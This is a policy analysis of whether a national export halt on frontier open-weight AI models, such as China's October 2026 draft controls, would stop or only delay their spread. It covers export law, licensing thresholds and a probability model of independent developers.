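# Would a national halt on exporting frontier open-weight AI models stop their spread?

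## What an export halt would control, and what stopping diffusion would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the file and, with enough hardware, run it. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become the world's default source of these models, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring licences to export the strongest of them. The newsletter ChinaTalk analysed the draft in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

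If a country with leading AI laboratories forbids its developers to publish their best weights abroad, who outside the country can still obtain the same capability, and how much later? An export halt here means a national ban on making frontier weights available outside the country, or a licence requirement that officials apply as a ban. "Frontier" means the most capable models at a given date, and the "open frontier" means the most capable open-weight ones. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new holders and new users, two groups that need to be considered separately.

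### Weights, open releases and remote access

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through billions of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the multipliers. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, distinguishes weights from other factors that shape a model's performance, such as its architecture (the layout of the calculation), training data and training procedure. A developer can sell the use of a model without giving away the weights by keeping them on its own servers and offering an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends inputs and receives outputs. The developer can then monitor that traffic, refuse a customer or switch the model off.

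Publishing the weights ends this control. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of new examples) for far less than a new model costs. They can also shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, remove its safeguards and pass on the altered copy. They don't have to send data back to the developer, which helps a hospital with confidential records and equally helps someone who wants to conceal what they are doing. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the freedom to use a model at will extends to cyber attacks.

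Running a large open-weight model takes much more hardware than storing it. Several Chinese laboratories have models near or above one trillion parameters (each parameter is one weight), according to ChinaTalk. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed generally means holding the whole file in fast memory, which takes at least eight data-centre chips with about 140 gigabytes each. Many users will rent access to a hosted copy instead. Once weights are public, as the Manhattan Institute points out, any company with servers can offer the model to customers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks.

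An exporting government's power over remote use therefore depends on who hosts the model. Foreign customers of the developer's own API rely on the developer and the government that regulates it, while those of an independent host rely only on a copy that is already abroad.

Governments have also differed over whether remote use counts as an export. China's draft would leave access through APIs, websites and apps outside the controls, so foreigners could still use a restricted model even if they could not lawfully obtain its weights (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The United States, by contrast, restricted remote use in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could access two hosted models from the American company Anthropic (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the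 Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could do this because the weights were on servers it controlled. An order to a developer could not disable a model that runs on thousands of other people's machines.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can modify the model but does not learn from them how to build its successor. ChinaTalk notes that the training data, the software that prepares it, and the training code usually stay private, even when the weights and architecture are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the data and code. Laboratories also have know-how that may never appear in a technical paper, such as which mixtures of data failed, or how to keep a training run going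 when some of its thousands of chips break down.

### From training run to release

To build a frontier model, engineers first collect and filter text, code and images, choose an architecture, and test their choices on small models. They then begin base training, also called pre-training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, along the way. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but follows instructions poorly.

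Base training has usually been the most expensive stage. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. The six breaks down into two operations per parameter to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out the corrections. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 33 trillion tokens. It needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly where ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, places the largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58 days for it, before counting the experiments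 that came earlier. A person who downloads the finished weights is spared all of this expense, and a laboratory that wants to match the model independently is not.

Later training makes the base model useful. In fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples of good answers, some of which may come from another developer's model (a practice called distillation). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and long multi-step tasks comes from this stage.

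Once the model is finished, the developer decides whether to release it, and that choice is independent of the training. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world, but Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that the company launched the latest edition of its flagship without the weights. A developer can also publish the base model and keep the fine-tuned version to itself.

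An export halt acts at this last step. The laboratory keeps its chips, staff and data, and can still train the next model. A government can control more than the weights, as China's draft does by also listing checkpoints, source code and training techniques. Even then, the controls apply only to technology that leaves the country, so they don't stop a foreign laboratory from training its own model with its own methods.

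Anyone in the country who can download a model's weights can pass them on to a foreigner. A strict halt on foreign release would therefore come close to a halt on all public release, since developers could give the weights only to domestic customers they can identify and trust.

### Reversing, stopping and delaying

People who disagree about whether such a halt would "work" often have different results in mind.

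Reversal, in which people abroad lose models they already have, is the least plausible result. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, can take a file down, but NTIA observes that people who have already downloaded it can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model without a platform, using BitTorrent, a protocol that shares files directly between users' computers and has no central server to shut down. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be asked to remove them. Foreign governments could therefore reduce the use of a big model on their own territory, although copies would remain. The exporting country has no such authority over foreign hosts, so its own ban would not reduce that use.

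Stopping the spread of future capability would mean that nobody abroad ever obtains weights better than those already published, from any source. Beijing is not shutting off the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). But a government can shut off only its own country's outflow. For the spread to stop, developers everywhere else would also have to be unable or unwilling to publish comparable models, and no insider or thief could leak the weights. These conditions would have to hold indefinitely.

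A halt could delay diffusion without stopping it. Let T₀ be the date on which a halted laboratory would have published a model of a given capability, and T₁ the date on which people abroad get comparable open weights from anyone. The delay is T₁ − T₀, and stopping is the extreme case in which T₁ never arrives. If a developer in another country would have published an equally capable model in the same month, the delay is close to zero, however strictly the government enforces the halt. If the nearest alternative is a year behind, the delay could be about a year. The halt may also change T₁, because rivals might release models sooner to fill the gap, or progress more slowly because they had been learning from the models that no longer appear.

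The delay will not be the same for everyone. In September 2026 the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best models of any kind, and later reports suggest that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These figures are second-hand and rough, but if they are close, a customer who is content with remote access could often buy the capability from a closed American service before the open version existed. For that customer, a halt on exporting weights would mean little more than a higher price. The loss would fall on users who need their own copy of the model, such as a hospital that wants to keep its records in-house, a researcher who studies the model's internals, a start-up wary of depending on a foreign supplier's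 API (with some reason, after June 2026), or an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring.

### The sceptical argument and the case for delay

The argument that one country cannot stop the spread rests on three claims that people usually treat as one: released weights cannot be recalled, other laboratories can repeat the work, and enough independent developers exist to do so. Each claim needs different evidence and gives a reason to doubt a different outcome.

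Releasing a model's weights is irreversible if usable copies survive outside the government's reach. The evidence that this happens is strong, and Khawam, who thinks export controls still have a role, concedes that developers lose control once the weights are out. Licence terms do little to restore that control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted open models from the American company Meta although the licence forbade it. But irreversibility applies only to models that are already public, not to those still on a laboratory's servers.

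Replicability is harder to establish. A second laboratory has to reach a comparable capability through its own training run, without the first one's weights, at a cost it can afford and soon enough to matter. Many national models fail that test. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives two examples. Rakuten launched its AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but its configuration files showed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A halt would leave such projects with the base models they already have, but those models would become outdated.

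China's history gives more support to sceptics of a halt. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama models. A little over two years after the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek released R1, whose capability and efficiency surprised investors worldwide. Dependence on another country's weights can evidently end, but ending it took China time, and its success does not show that others could do it as quickly.

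The claim that there are many developers depends on each being both able to train a comparable model and willing to publish it. Sceptics have mostly made their case about an American ban. One article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models, and another expects export controls to destroy open access without effectively reducing foreign risks. The argument does not simply carry over to a Chinese ban, which would remove the models expected to replace American ones. American laboratories have the ability, but the Manhattan Institute describes their open releases as voluntary one-offs and says that the leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. Willingness matters all the more because, as the first Just Security article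 also says, most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch. They get open weights only if one of the few organisations that can train such a model decides to release its weights.

Supporters of a halt can fully accept that released models cannot be recalled and still argue that withholding the next model delays progress at the open frontier. For the halt to cause that delay, the halted laboratories must be clearly ahead of other open developers, those developers must not catch up quickly or publish stronger models they have kept private, and the withheld weights must not leak. A single well-resourced developer abroad with a comparable model and a reason to publish it would undo most of the delay.

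## What the export rules written so far cover and exempt

Two governments have written export rules that name the weights of AI models. The United States wrote its rules in January 2025, and China drafted its own in October 2026. Both exempt weights that anyone can already download, but they differ on the first release of a strong model. Under the American rules, publishing a model's weights removes it from the controls altogether. The Chinese draft would require a licence for the release, which officials have said they would grant automatically.

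### Publication in American export law

The US Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including items with military uses. The regulations do not apply to software or technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Files on a website open to everyone and papers in a public library both qualify. A developer can therefore publish weights on Hugging Face without permission, but could need a licence to send the same weights privately to one foreign customer.

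The exclusion for published material lets a developer post a file for anyone to download even if the developer is barred from selling it to a foreign buyer, which is odd if the aim is to keep a capability from foreigners. The exclusion makes more sense for the scientific papers and textbooks it has traditionally protected. Officials can narrow it by regulation, and have done so for some encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make a gun. An American halt on open weights would need a similar exception to the exclusion, and developers would probably challenge it in court on free-speech grounds.

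In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress found that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. The export regulations include a test for this, called foreign availability, which applies to items the United States controls on national security grounds. An item meets the test if a comparable one is in fact available from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The Commerce Department can then lift the control, unless the president decides that lifting it would harm national security.

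Open weights would easily meet this test's requirement on quantity, because a single published file can supply everyone, while a foreign maker of machine tools may be able to supply only a few dozen a year. The argument would be about quality, which has no agreed measure for AI models. Two models with the same average score may differ widely in programming or in Arabic. The test also concerns what buyers can get now. It would identify a ban that causes no delay because an equal model is already out, but it could not weigh a delay of nine months against one of two years.

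NTIA's 2024 report, which President Biden requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI, focused on how much risk open weights add to the risk that closed models and older tools, such as search engines, already pose. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them.

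The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule a few months later, in January 2025, its final month in office. The rule added an entry to the US control list, ECCN (export control classification number) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Commerce Department officials said they left out open models because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. They also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, since a foreign buyer who could not get the closed model would download the open one instead. The threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever anyone published a stronger open model. This follows the reasoning of foreign availability, except that American open releases would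 count as well as foreign ones.

A laboratory could also have exempted its own model from ECCN 4E091 by publishing the weights. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply (ChinaTalk, 2026), so there is no evidence of how this exemption would have worked in practice or how the rule would have affected the spread of weights. The department's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models did not cover open weights.

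### From the July talks to Announcement No. 48

China's draft grew out of talks between officials and companies. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* relays a July 2026 Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month meeting leading firms, including Alibaba, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Officials from the state planning commission also took part. The talks covered limiting foreign users' access to China's most advanced models, both closed ones and some with open weights. The same sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also considered making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology, and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

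At the 2026 World AI Conference, however, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing. Announcement No. 48 of 2026, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October, reflects both the push for controls and the support for openness. It controls transfers of the technology but not remote use, which makes it narrower in one important respect than the controls discussed in July.

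The announcement proposes additions to an existing list, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Exporters may not send out the prohibited technologies and need a licence for the restricted ones. CSET read the addition of battery manufacturing technologies in July 2025 as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in them. ChinaTalk likewise describes the recent catalogue as a list of fields, such as rare earths and magnets, in which China's dominance of production gives it leverage. If officials chose the AI entries the same way, they must think that foreigners could not easily replace the best Chinese models. The ministry gave a different reason, the danger that "non-state actors" would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, though China may want both leverage and security.

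Of the 40 technologies in the draft, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The restricted entry that matters most for open models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for improving training and speeding up inference (running a finished model).

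That list is wider than the American one, which dealt with weights. It adds source code and training techniques, so Chinese officials would also control part of the training recipe, making independent replication harder. They could control only the parts that are still secret. The draft exempts methods already disclosed in a published paper, and Chinese laboratories have won foreign users largely by publishing their architectures along with their weights.

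Separate entries cover models based on their training data. Exporters could not send out models that were trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service. They would need a licence for those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that exporting weights trained on the data would be covered even if the data itself stayed in the country. A model is exempt from the important-data entry if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material and the developer meets several further conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the data in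 its answers. It is also exempt if the data was lawfully available to the public.

### One threshold is enough

The draft covers a large model's core technology if the model reaches 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of capability, which a note defines as ranking in the world's top ten. Early accounts disagreed about how these conditions combine. The Straits Times described the controlled models as those trained on important data *and* containing at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the top ten. On that reading, a developer could export the weights of a model of any size if it was trained without important data and ranked outside the top ten.

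The rules are better read as requiring a licence when a model meets any one of the three thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, whose sources include the announcement's annex and the ministry's answers to journalists, calls the three conditions alternatives. The firm also explains that the exclusions for important data apply only to the entry on important data, not to the entry on core technology. A model trained without sensitive data can therefore still need a licence because of its size. ChinaTalk reads the draft the same way. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, also puts "or" between two trillion parameters and world-leading capability. The Straits Times seems to have merged two neighbouring entries. The ministry's answers, as reproduced in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術*, cover which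 activities count as exports but not how the thresholds combine, so that question has to be settled by the annex.

### Which models cross the thresholds

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026, according to the Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The threshold comes from the United States, where it appeared in Biden's executive order and then in the diffusion rule, and California has since adopted it in SB 53, its law on frontier models. The Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice. But the threshold was chosen for American laboratories, which have more chips, and it did not restrict any Chinese model at the time of the draft.

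Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 exceed the two-trillion-parameter threshold: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models that large, although ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed the threshold.

A model can be far above one limit and far below the other because Chinese laboratories often use a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many sub-networks, and only a few of them work on any given token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, while the parameter threshold counts them all. By Alibaba's naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token. Suppose that its engineers trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure). The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives

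6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would need about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same text, five times the limit. With only 95 billion parameters in use per token, Alibaba would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold alone would miss the models that Chinese officials most want to cover, which is presumably why they added a parameter count.

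The parameter count is easier to manipulate, since the laboratory chooses it. The developer of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model could get under the limit by removing about a sixth of the parameters, for instance by including fewer sub-networks, without changing the part that works on each token. The model would probably lose some capability, though longer training might recover part of it. Larger models would have to lose a greater share of their parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, and those would have to shrink by 60 to 80 per cent to fit under the limit.

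The ranking threshold would stop some of this avoidance, because a slimmed-down model that still ranked among the world's ten best would need a licence. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking can be for overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide call volume (how often customers' software uses the model), safety or training efficiency, and that a high rank on any one of these might be enough. A small, cheap model could therefore qualify by being popular. The draft refers only to "mainstream" testing bodies and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, without naming any, and their rankings often disagree.

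Timing is also a problem. Outside testers can usually rank a model only once they can use it, and customers cannot generate call volume before it launches. If a laboratory publishes the weights on the first day, they are public and outside the controls before the model has a rank. The ranking threshold would work better against a laboratory that first offers a model as a service and releases the weights months later. It could also cover a ranked model's unpublished checkpoints and training code. For a first-day release, officials would have to rely on the parameter count, or on private evaluations that the draft's definition does not appear to include.

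### Would a first open release need a licence?

The exemption for public technology covers technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means, according to IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), which closely follows the announcement. The published weights of Kimi K3 and every earlier Chinese model therefore stay exempt, as does everything that foreigners have built on them. A developer might argue that a new release also qualifies, because publishing the weights puts them in the public domain. American law treats publication this way.

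The ministry's other statements count against this argument. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson lists open-sourcing among the activities that would receive automatic licences, along with Chinese-run computing centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. Open-sourcing would not need a licence if a first release already counted as public. The two provisions are consistent only if they apply in sequence. The weights of a model above a threshold are restricted technology until the developer publishes them under an automatically granted licence, after which they are public and anyone may pass them on.

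An automatic licence involves much less procedure than the ordinary one. Under China's regulations on technology trade, an exporter of restricted technology normally applies for approval before serious negotiations, waits up to 30 working days for a decision, and applies again for the licence once it has a signed contract. An open release has no negotiations, contract or identifiable buyer, so the ordinary procedure hardly fits it. According to the spokesperson, an export under an automatic licence could go ahead on registration. As the ministry explains it, the draft would therefore not halt exports of open models.

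A licence requirement would still give officials the means to impose a halt. According to etnet, the ministry said such exports would "basically" leave as soon as the exporter reports them, which allows for exceptions. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Akin, notes that the ministry has not released all the details of these concessions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force. Once a release needs a licence, officials may be able to withdraw the automatic treatment for a particular model, or for all models above some level, without rewriting the catalogue. Under the American approach, officials would first have to change the definition of published technology.

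Some models might never qualify for an automatic licence. The prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code and alters it to evade detection, if the AI meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that classification may depend on whether a system is designed mainly for such sensitive uses. A general-purpose model that writes excellent attack code is harder to classify. If officials prohibited its export, its developer could not apply for a licence, and could not lawfully publish the weights without first removing the dangerous ability.

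The announcement's treatment of other industries shows where the drafters expected strict controls to work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), they offered solar manufacturing neither an exemption for public technology nor automatic licences. They also extended the solar control to production equipment such as furnaces and wafer-slicing machines, which customs officers can stop at a port. In biomedicine, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the concessions do not apply to the prohibited work on modifying pathogens. The drafters were thus willing to impose a flat ban where they saw enough danger, but chose not to impose one on open weights in general. They may have doubted that such a ban would work, or they may have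 valued the foreign users whom open models attract, but the text does not give their reason.

The spokesperson also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, for work such as capacity-building and technology sharing. A ministry can treat countries differently only when a company sends weights to a known recipient, because a public download is open to members and non-members alike. Any attempt to favour some countries would therefore push officials towards private transfers and away from open release.

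### Remote use and deployment abroad

The ministry judges other ways of reaching foreign customers by whether restricted technology leaves China. It exempts remote use of models on Chinese servers because no weights leave the country. This exemption may not cover prohibited models, since the entry on core data is aimed at models provided as services. For other models, the exemption lets foreign developers collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, unless the Chinese company prevents this.

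Moving the model to a server abroad is an export, even if the same Chinese company owns the model throughout. If the company also owns the foreign cloud, it may get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk more controllable there. That does not apply to a cloud owned by a foreign company. The Straits Times mentions that Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, and a similar arrangement for a restricted model with unpublished weights could need a full licence. The ministry's test does not cover a copy passed from one foreign holder to another, since nothing leaves China.

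The ministry also excluded lightweight versions that run locally on a user's device. Phones and laptops cannot hold a two-trillion-parameter model, but they can run a compressed or distilled version of one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not given a detailed technical definition, and they warn companies against relying on an "on-device" label. A broad definition would let much of a restricted model's ability leave the country in smaller models.

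### Registration since 16 October

One part of the announcement took effect the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, and in any other cases the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

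ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The rule addresses how a capability can spread without any release of weights when a foreign buyer acquires a company, including its unpublished code and the people who know how to train the model.

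Whether an open release needs registration is less certain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of licensing for use abroad, and an open-weight licence permits foreigners to use the weights. On the registration form, exporters are also asked to explain exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register. A cautious developer with a new model above two trillion parameters would probably register before releasing it. Registering means informing the ministry and does not require its approval.

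The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the additions to the catalogue as proposals. Until they take effect, the ministry cannot grant or refuse licences under them, so there is no record by which to judge how freely it would approve exports of open models.

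## Theory: how the number of independent developers limits one country's ban

If Chinese officials started refusing licences for open releases, developers elsewhere could still publish comparable models. The effect of the refusals would depend on how many such developers there are, how willing they are to publish and how soon they could do it. A small probability model shows how these factors interact. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of the real industry.

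### The chance that anyone releases

Let N developers each be able to reach a given capability, and let each release its weights with probability p, independently of the others. Each withholds with probability 1 − p, and all of them withhold with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one releases is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With twelve developers and p = 0.2, P is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. If eight of the twelve are in a country that bans release, four remain, and P falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A release is still more likely than not, even though the ban has removed two-thirds of the developers and each of the others will probably withhold its model.

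The result depends heavily on p.

| Each developer's chance of releasing | P with twelve developers | P with four | P with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 46% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 93% | 59% | 36% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 94% | 75% |

If developers are very reluctant to publish, a ban cuts the chance of a release almost in proportion to the number of developers it removes, but if they are willing, it hardly changes that chance. A long list of capable laboratories is therefore weak evidence against a ban unless some of them are also inclined to publish.

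It also matters which developers the ban removes. Suppose the eight halted laboratories each had a 28 per cent chance of releasing and the other four each had only a 4 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent and P before the ban is still about 94 per cent, but P after the ban drops to 15 per cent. A Chinese ban might resemble this example more than the first, if the Manhattan Institute is right that American open releases are voluntary one-offs.

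A developer's p can also differ from model to model. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his AI newsletter, reports that Meta launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. Whether Meta counts as a willing releaser therefore depends on the capability in question.

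### How long the first release takes

To add time, let each developer's release date follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that a given developer has published nothing by time t is then e^(−t/m). The chance that none of the N has published is that figure multiplied by itself N times, e^(−Nt/m), which is another exponential distribution with a shorter mean:

expected wait for the first release = m / N

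If m is 24 months, the first release takes two months on average with twelve developers and six with four, so the ban adds four months by cutting twelve developers to four. Losing three of those four would add another eighteen months, because a single developer takes 24 months on average. Most of a ban's delay therefore comes from removing the last few developers, who are the most likely to be in other countries.

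A developer with a mean wait of 24 months has a 20 per cent chance of releasing within a little over five months, so the earlier figures of 93 and 59 per cent are the chances of at least one release in that period. Over a full year, the chances rise to more than 99 per cent without the ban and 86 per cent with it. The ban therefore looks much less effective over the longer period, though there is still about a 14 per cent chance that the four remaining developers publish nothing all year.

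*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies this mathematics to the people who want the capability. Each of them may have several routes to it, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and foreign releases, and the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a spy agency can either wait for the four remaining developers, whose first release comes after six months on average, or steal comparable weights, which takes twelve months on average. Its rates are 1/6 and 1/12 per month, which sum to 1/4, so it waits four months on average, while a hospital that can only wait for a release waits six. In Commey's own illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years and ordinary defenders after 1.43.

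Under an exponential distribution, a developer that has worked on a model for twenty months is no closer to releasing it than one that started yesterday. Real training has stages that follow one another, and Commey notes that adding up sequential tasks does not generally produce an exponential distribution. This affects the result because dividing by N is only correct when release dates are widely spread. Suppose every developer needs 18 months to gather chips and data and train the model, then faces an exponential wait with a mean of six months. The average developer still takes 24 months, but the first release now comes after 18.5 months with twelve developers and 19.5 months with four. A ban that cuts the number from twelve to four therefore adds one month, instead of the four months it would add if the whole 24 months were exponential. If every developer took exactly 24 months, a ban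 that left even one of them free to release would add no delay.

### The unilateralist's curse

One reason a developer might release a model that most of its peers consider too dangerous is that it overestimates the value of releasing it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the true value is negative, nobody should act. But each member acts if their own estimate is positive, and it takes only one to act, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though the average estimate may be sound. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

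In the curse, each member wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The earlier formula then gives the chance that at least one member acts. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, each member has a 16 per cent chance of acting. The chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent with four members and 87 per cent with twelve. The highest of twelve estimates is too high by 1.6 standard deviations on average. If a ban removes eight of the twelve developers at random, the highest remaining estimate is still too high by 1.0 standard deviation on average.

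*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which makes an earlier version of the argument, proves that the chance of a mistaken action approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit that rules out a big enough mistake. Even if the members lean towards caution, the chance keeps rising with their number. They can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. In one worked example, the right threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two members and 1 for four. Developers who reasoned this way would become less willing to release as their number grew, which would offset some of the effect of a larger N.

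The curse is milder for actions that others can undo, although undoing them still takes effort. It is most severe for open releases, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer that withholds its weights, however, can change its mind at any time. If the four remaining developers each make a fresh decision on three occasions, with p = 0.2 every time, there are twelve chances of a release and P returns to 93 per cent. That overstates the problem, because a developer that withheld for lasting reasons will probably do so again, but reasons do change. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project.

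A government can lift the unilateralist's curse within its borders by making one decision for all its developers, but the curse still applies between countries. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone defers to national law, the nation that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Lifting the curse internationally requires countries to decide together. As an example of a shared pause, Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

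AI developers are not purely altruistic and may release a model to win customers, which gives them an extra reason to act against the common good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher can put forward a doubtful drug candidate because later trials will catch its side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. Open weights fit his exception well because there is no later trial between publication and use.

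*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. This objection concerns whether a release would be harmful, and doesn't change how the number of developers limits a halt. If many developers can publish independently, one government will struggle to prevent a release, whether it is harmful or useful.

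### When developers' decisions move together

The model's least realistic assumption is that developers are independent. Laboratories watch each other, buy similar chips and answer to governments that copy each other's rules. Commey's version makes the same assumption, and he acknowledges that it rules out common shocks.

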